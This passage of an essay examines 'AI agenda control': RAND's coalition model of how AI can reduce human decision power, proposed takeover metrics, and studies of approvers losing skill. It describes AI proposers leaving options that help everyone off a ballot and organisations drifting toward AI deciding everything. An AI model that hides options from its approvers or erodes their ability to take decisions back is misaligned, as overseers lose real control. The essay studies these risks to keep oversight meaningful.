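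A person can keep more control by choosing the problem. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ways of generating product ideas and found the most variety among people working without AI. The second most varied ideas came from people picking the problem and the AI proposing a solution. A more varied set of ideas gives an approver more to choose from, though the ideas aren't necessarily better.

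### Counting who can settle a decision

The experiments study one person at a time, but Moon and Boudreaux, the RAND researchers whose term "AI agenda control" appeared at the start, model groups. They start with the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a decision whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

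A committee of five people that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, each with three members. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce people's control, and each affects the measures differently.

| Change | Minimal coalitions | Made up only of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 coalitions of 3 | 10 |
| Two people lose their seats (human disenfranchisement) | 3 coalitions of 2 | 3 |
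| AI systems take two of the five seats (AI enfranchisement) | 10 coalitions of 3 | 1 |
| An AI system writes every option (AI agenda control) | 10 coalitions of 3 | 10 |

The committee can adopt only what the AI system proposes, so the system is in effect a member of every group that can bring about a change. If one counts only votes, though, the last row looks the same as the first. Applying the measures to AI agenda control therefore requires counting the right to propose as well as the right to vote.

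In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to track how far they are from this state, set a minimum human presence for high-stakes decisions, and check whether they could still take a decision back from AI.

The measures are based on coalitions, so they capture only formal power. A committee member who approves everything unread counts as much as one who studies each proposal, and a system that always offers what the committee wants counts the same as one that offers the worst thing the committee will accept. The end state is a mathematical result, so evidence is needed to establish how close any real organisation is to it and whether that organisation could recover.

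In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. The override rate has the same weakness as the approval rate, because it falls both when people stop paying attention and when the recommendations improve. The other two measures are easier to interpret. RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, but Boudreaux's and Moon's accounts of the model don't yet include measurements from real organisations.

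Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States for *From Tool to Agent*. Clinicians still made the final decision on a diagnosis. Bank staff had to explain loan decisions that a system had made. In management, an AI's recommendation sometimes became the expected course of action. A manager may then still have the formal right to reject it, but she has to justify doing so, and she remains accountable if she accepts it.

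### Options that never reach the approver

Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options an AI leaves out. Ji (2026) argues more broadly, in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, that AI systems can help determine which futures look realistic and which don't come up. Before any official considers a case, a welfare agency's software may turn a family's need into a predicted cost, and a school's may turn merit into a score. A person can have plenty of options without having had any part in deciding what they were.

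Ji argues from philosophy and examples and doesn't measure how often this happens. Ali's games demonstrate it on a small scale. Each representative who asked for a plan that helped everyone had found a good one, but in most games the proposer left all such plans off the ballot. Those representatives knew what they were missing, while a user who sees one of a thousand possible programs doesn't know what the others are.

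Users can want fewer questions about how to do a task without wanting somebody else to choose its result. The opposing view is that people use AI assistants because they narrow the options, and that an assistant would be useless if it showed users a thousand sorting routines or asked about every variable name. Anthropic's figures partly support this view, since users wrote the rules that spare them from approval requests, and many turned the requests off. But those rules cover routine steps, and users still reject many plans.

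Leaving out an option does no harm if the approver would never have picked it. Developers could test this by showing a random sample of users a few options that the system would normally drop and counting how often they choose one. If they almost never do, the system is ranking options as its users would. A high count would mean the system is making choices users would want to make themselves.

### Whether approvers lose the skill

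An approver who can no longer do the work herself has a worse fallback if she rejects a proposal, which strengthens the proposer. Many writers on AI expect approvers to lose this ability. Boudreaux gives lost expertise as one reason people might be unable to take back control, and Feng and colleagues list loss of skill among the gradual harms of autonomous systems. A paper on "competence debt", cited by He and colleagues, offers a conceptual framework for the problem but does not measure it.

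Qin and colleagues found that people who used the AI from the start had less confidence in their own creativity and took less credit for the result. Their view of themselves changed after about half an hour, but their ability may not have. A study by He and colleagues tracked developers for more than two years, but it measured their output with AI available, which rose the longer they used it. Showing a loss of skill would require testing people without AI before and after months of use and comparing them with similar people who hadn't used it.

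Some people have little skill to lose. In He and colleagues' data, managers gained the most from adopting AI, with about 86 percent more pull requests a month, perhaps because many had written little code before. Boudreaux says he can now build apps he could never have made. People in that position had a poor fallback without AI, so the AI's program is a clear gain for them.

A study would also need to test the ability to write code separately from the ability to read it. An engineer who can write a sorting routine has something to fall back on if she refuses the system's version, but she needs to be able to read that version to see that it is too elaborate or leaves a copy of the customer records on a shared disk. An engineer who reviews code all day may lose the ability to write it but still read it well, and one who approves without reading may lose both abilities. Boudreaux sets out his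 own ideas before he asks the model anything, because he worries that he will otherwise tend to accept whatever it gives him.
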